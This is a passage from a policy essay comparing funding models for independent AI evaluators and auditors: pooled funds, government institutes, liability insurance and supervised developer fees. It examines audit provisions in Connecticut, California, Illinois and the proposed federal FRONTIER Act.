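The plan is weaker on what happens if a company stops paying. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, to convene the founding members and provide the first money, so joining would presumably be voluntary. A company that supplied 40 per cent of the budget could influence whom the fund hired without saying anything, because everyone there would know how much money the fund would lose if it left. A compulsory levy would remove that threat, but the companies could still press together for easier tests, and the plan gives them a way to do so by letting industry help define the approved methods.

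Capital spending is also an awkward basis for the levy. It includes data centres and chips a company owns but not computing power it rents, and OpenAI and Anthropic have rented much of theirs. Google and Meta would therefore pay a lot, while OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers METR evaluates most often, could pay rather little. A better measure is the one used in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) to determine which developers the bill covers. It counts all spending on developing, training, securing and evaluating AI, however a company records it in its accounts.

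Koivula and Tlaie draw on German boiler inspection. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an inspection association that grew into the TÜV inspection bodies. The association also insured boilers, so its members presumably shared the cost when an inspector missed a fault, whereas members of the AI fund would share only the cost of inspections.

The fund also couldn't force a developer to accept the assessor the fund had chosen. Koivula and Tlaie say that assessors must have sufficient access, and suggest secure test environments to protect companies' secrets. But if a developer still refused, a voluntary fund could do little more than complain or expel that developer.

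### A pool with two kinds of payer

The US Environmental Protection Agency and the makers of cars and engines have jointly funded the Health Effects Institute, an American nonprofit that studies how air pollution affects health, since 1980, with each side typically paying about half. One committee of scientists chooses the studies, and a second committee, which had no part in choosing them, reviews the results. The institute publishes the results whichever side they help.

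Its best-known work began in the late 1990s. Two large American studies had linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths, and the agency relied on them when it tightened its limits. Industry groups doubted the findings and wanted the underlying data, which included confidential information about the people studied. The institute arranged for an outside team, led by the statistician Daniel Krewski, to reanalyse the data, and in 2000 the team largely confirmed the original results. Car makers had paid half of the institute's budget, so it was hard for them to dismiss it as biased toward the regulator.

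The institute's two payers, a regulator and industry, want different things, which probably matters more than the pooling itself. Neither has much use for a study that the other won't believe. If AI developers alone paid into a fund, no payer would have a reason to oppose lenient tests, since they would all benefit from them. A government that matched their contributions could provide that opposition, as long as it wasn't also trying to help the developers grow.

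The comparison is imperfect. A finding that fine particles are harmful affects every car maker, whereas an AI fund would judge one company's model at a time, sometimes just before a release. Scientists can also sample the air without a car maker's permission, while AI evaluators may need the developer's permission to test a model.

### Government evaluators

A government institute doesn't have to please customers or donors. Lawmakers can also give it the right to enter a company and see its records, as they did for nuclear inspectors, whereas a charity or voluntary fund can't get that right for itself.

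The right applies only within the country that grants it, however, and most of the leading developers are American. The US government blocked early access to new models for Britain's AI Security Institute, and lifted the block only in October 2026. British taxpayers fund the institute, so it had no developer's fee to lose, but the US government could still cut off its early access.

Smaller countries' institutes can depend on other governments as well as on developers. Adan and colleagues also examined three joint testing exercises by an international network of government AI institutes. In each exercise, the institutes that led the testing ran the models. For a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated test material into Kiswahili. Singapore and Britain led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running a model.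 Kenya contributed substantially but may not have been able to repeat the tests and check the result.

The other danger is domestic political pressure, because a government that sees its AI companies as national champions may not welcome a report that would delay one of them. A budget fixed for several years and a legal duty to publish would help an AI institute resist this pressure. So would keeping it out of any department whose job is to promote the industry. Japan's nuclear regulator sat in such a department before the Fukushima accident.

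### Insurance

The Institute for Law and AI proposes a different solution to the problem of developers hiring their own evaluators. Its essay in AI Frontiers suggests making developers buy liability insurance, so that an insurer would risk its own capital if it wrongly cleared a dangerous developer. Compulsory insurance would also help insurers get access to developers' records, because an insurer could refuse to cover a developer that hid them, and a developer that no insurer would cover couldn't legally operate.

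This works well for car accidents, which are frequent enough for insurers to learn when they have mispriced the risk. AI catastrophes would be much rarer. Suppose an insurer sells $1 billion of cover to each of five developers and thinks each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a full claim in any year. It needs to charge each developer $1 million a year just to pay the expected claims. If the true chance is 1 in 100, it should charge $10 million. But there would still be about a 60 per cent chance of no claims in a decade, so the insurer could easily undercharge tenfold for ten years without finding out.

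The policy limit causes another problem. Once a disaster has used up the $1 billion of cover, the insurer loses no more even if the damage reaches $100 billion, so it has no financial reason to care about the additional damage, even though that damage matters to everyone else.

Developers would also shop around for insurers. The lowest quote would often come from the insurer that most underestimated the risk, so a developer could end up with an overoptimistic assessor even if every insurer was honest. Unlike an auditor, an insurer that underestimates the risk eventually has to pay the resulting claims, provided it is still solvent.

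Supporters of insurance accept some of these difficulties. Koivula and Tlaie like the idea of lower premiums for companies that undergo credible assessments, but note that AI's risks are more systemic and global than those of cars, and that strong liability laws would have to come first. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, add that insurers have no trusted outside source of information on catastrophic AI risks. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from policies. Those requests suggest that some insurers would rather not cover these risks at all.

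Insurers therefore look more promising as customers for evaluators than as replacements for them. An evaluator working for an insurer would have a client that wanted the truth, at least about losses within the policy limit. The public might still learn very little, because an insurer has no obvious reason to publish the findings.

### Fees under supervision

Brundage and colleagues make the main case for letting developers keep paying auditors, under supervision. They want a large private industry of auditors, both companies and nonprofits, because they doubt that governments alone will have enough expertise, staff or speed. Fees suit such an industry because they grow with the amount of work, whereas donations and public budgets may not.

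Brundage and colleagues propose safeguards for the fees. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and people moving between a developer and an auditor would have to wait out a cooling-off period. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over the nonprofit's standards. The model for this nonprofit is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

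Rules of this kind can fail badly. Gujarat's pollution auditors misreported despite certification and compulsory rotation, and government inspections of ethics boards mostly found faults in paperwork. An auditor of auditors would therefore have to repeat a random sample of assessments, with the same access as the original auditor. It would need some of the scarcest experts in the field, and would have to hire them from the organisations it supervised or from developers.

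The table applies the same four questions to all five designs.

| | Who can stop the money? | Who chooses the evaluator and what the public sees? | Can the developer punish the evaluator by withholding access? | Does it make findings easier to check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donations | Donors, when a grant ends | The developer chooses; the two sides negotiate over publication | Yes | No |
| Common fund | A big contributor, unless the levy is compulsory | The fund chooses; its rules could require publication | Yes, without a law | Only if the fund pays for repeat tests |
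| Government institute | The government | The government | Not where the law gives a right of entry | Only if others can repeat its tests |
| Compulsory insurance | The developer, by changing insurer | The developer chooses; the insurer need not publish | Only if another insurer will cover it | Slightly, because claims reveal some mistakes |
| Supervised fees | The developer, by changing auditor | The developer, within the supervisor's rules | Yes, without a law | Yes, if the supervisor repeats some of the work |

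Some of these designs would work better together. For instance, a compulsory levy could pay auditors while a supervisor assigns them and rechecks their work. American lawmakers have mostly favored versions of supervised fees.

### Connecticut and California

Connecticut enacted a broad AI law in May 2026 that includes a voluntary pilot for outside verification. BABL AI, an audit firm, says the pilot will start on 1 July 2027. The state can approve up to five verifiers, and a company whose model passes will get some protection in court. According to AI Frontiers, developers would typically choose and pay the verifiers in such schemes.

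A developer that wants legal protection has a reason to look for a lenient verifier. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) limits this risk in two ways. A company loses the protection if it acts recklessly, misleads the verifier on an important point or ignores a correction the verifier requires. The state can drop a verifier that isn't an independent third party, or whose poor methods allowed the kind of harm it was supposed to prevent.

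The state must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, after only about 18 months. The act suggests looking at how many companies took part, how innovation fared and whether the standards worked, but not at how the verifiers earned their money. The evaluators could still examine this, which would be worthwhile because a scheme with up to five verifiers might show whether companies tend to choose the most lenient one.

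California's SB 813 would have created a state commission to write standards for AI auditors. The commission would have had seven members, two from businesses that develop or deploy AI, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the bill as it stood in July. It could have suspended an auditor over a conflict of interest that impaired the auditor's independence, but the analysis mentions no limit on fees from developers. An earlier version let the commission charge the verifiers, according to AI Law Wiki's *California SB 813 AI Safety Commission 2026* (2026). The bill passed the state Senate 31 to 7 but failed in the Assembly.

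The committee's analysis also quotes Anthropic's June proposal for compulsory outside evaluation, which defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial interest in the developer and no major conflicts of interest among the staff on the review. An evaluator paid a flat fee would probably meet that definition. Under the proposal, evaluators would have to keep confidential information secret but could otherwise publish nearly anything, including their opinion of the developer's conduct during the review.

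### The audits Illinois will require

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require independent audits of the largest AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the similar laws in California and New York have no such requirement. Statements in September 2026 that no law requires outside evaluation overlooked the Illinois law. The oversight is partly excusable, because the audits don't begin until 2028 and need not include any model testing. Auditors will check whether a company obeys the act, including whether it follows its own published safety framework, so a company could follow a weak framework and still pass.

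Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer hires the auditor and may pay it, but can't make the payment depend on the audit's result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The audit report must list any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it, but the act doesn't require them to step aside.

The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether a developer can hire some auditors. Anthropic clearly can't hire Goodfire if it still owns part of the company. Accenture sells services built on Claude, but that might not rule it out as Anthropic's auditor if "financial interest" means only ownership. METR could do the audit without charging, since the act allows payment but doesn't require it. METR's donors could own any amount of Anthropic, because the rule covers only the auditor and the developer.

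A developer can't easily hide an unfavorable audit, since it must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. But it can hire a different auditor the following year. Publicly traded American companies must announce a change of financial auditor and disclose certain disagreements with the old one. Illinois could add the same rule for AI auditors at almost no cost.

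The auditor has better access than most evaluators do now, and can see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises, and may restrict note-taking. The developer also redacts the published report, though it must describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy allows. The act entitles state officials only to the redacted copy, so they may be unable to tell whether the developer removed a trade secret or something embarrassing.

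The penalties are small relative to the developers' revenue. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed set a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to have an audit, and $3 million for later ones. The act covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a first fine would be less than 0.2 per cent of a developer's yearly revenue.

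MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start gives the field roughly a year and a half to train enough auditors. The state could also use that time to address the problem of developers choosing their own auditors. The Senate's version makes each large developer pay a proportional share of the state's cost of administering the act. The legislature could collect audit fees the same way and have the state assign the auditors, which would turn developer-paid audits into something close to a compulsory pool. However, the state's emergency management office, which is in charge, would have to learn how to tell good AI auditors from bad ones.

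### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill would require large developers to hire an auditor each year to check that they follow their own safety frameworks, under rules much like those in Illinois. The very largest would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, which the Illinois audit does not assess.

| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act audit | FRONTIER Act verifier |
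|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | More than $500 million in revenue in a year | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Main question | Does the developer obey the act? | Does it follow its own framework? | Are the framework and safeguards adequate? |
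| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months |
| Payment | Allowed, but not by result | Allowed, but not by result | Left to regulations |
| Conflicts | No financial interest either way | No financial interest either way | Verifier must show independence from the AI industry |
| First to see the report | The developer | The developer | The developer and the government, at the same time |

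The provisions in the last row may matter as much as the rules on fees. If the government gets the verifier's report at the same moment as the developer, the developer can't persuade the verifier to soften it first. A senior member of the verifier's staff would also have to certify that the report omits nothing important. Verifiers could speak to the developer's personnel and inspect its systems, and officials could see the unredacted report. These provisions would all make a verifier less likely to suppress findings, even if the developer pays it.

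The developer would still choose its verifier, and the bill itself does not limit switching. Officials would write the rules on conflicts and funding within 180 days of the bill becoming law. They could cap the share of a verifier's income that comes from one developer, or require only disclosure. Either way, the requirement to show "independence from the artificial intelligence industry" will be hard to interpret, because a verifier's main customers would be AI developers.

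Fathom, the nonprofit that Freedman runs and that promotes this approach, expects competition to improve verifiers' methods and the government to revoke the licence of any verifier whose work fails in practice. A verifier would risk its licence if an AI model it had approved proved too dangerous, unless it had warned of the fault and recommended an adequate remedy. Verifiers therefore have a good reason to put warnings in writing. But if disasters are rare, a lenient verifier may go unexposed for many years, and its leniency could win it customers in the meantime.

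The bill also protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Without some protection, a single lawsuit could bankrupt a small nonprofit that took the work. Under the insurance proposal, by contrast, the assessor loses its own money if it is wrong.

The bill's most useful safeguard would let the Commerce Department order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate assessment findings", which seems to allow a second verifier to repeat the first one's work. If officials ordered these assessments at random, and not only after an accident, verifiers would face something like the surprise checks in Gujarat. The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on how independent the verifiers are.

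The bill was still before House committees in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. If it passes, it could prevent the Illinois audits from ever happening, because it would bar states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in areas that include outside auditing. Illinois might argue that obligations it enacted in 2026 aren't new. If the state lost that argument and Congress passed the bill in mid-2027, developers would have until mid-2028 to hire their first federal auditors, about six months after the Illinois requirement was due to begin.
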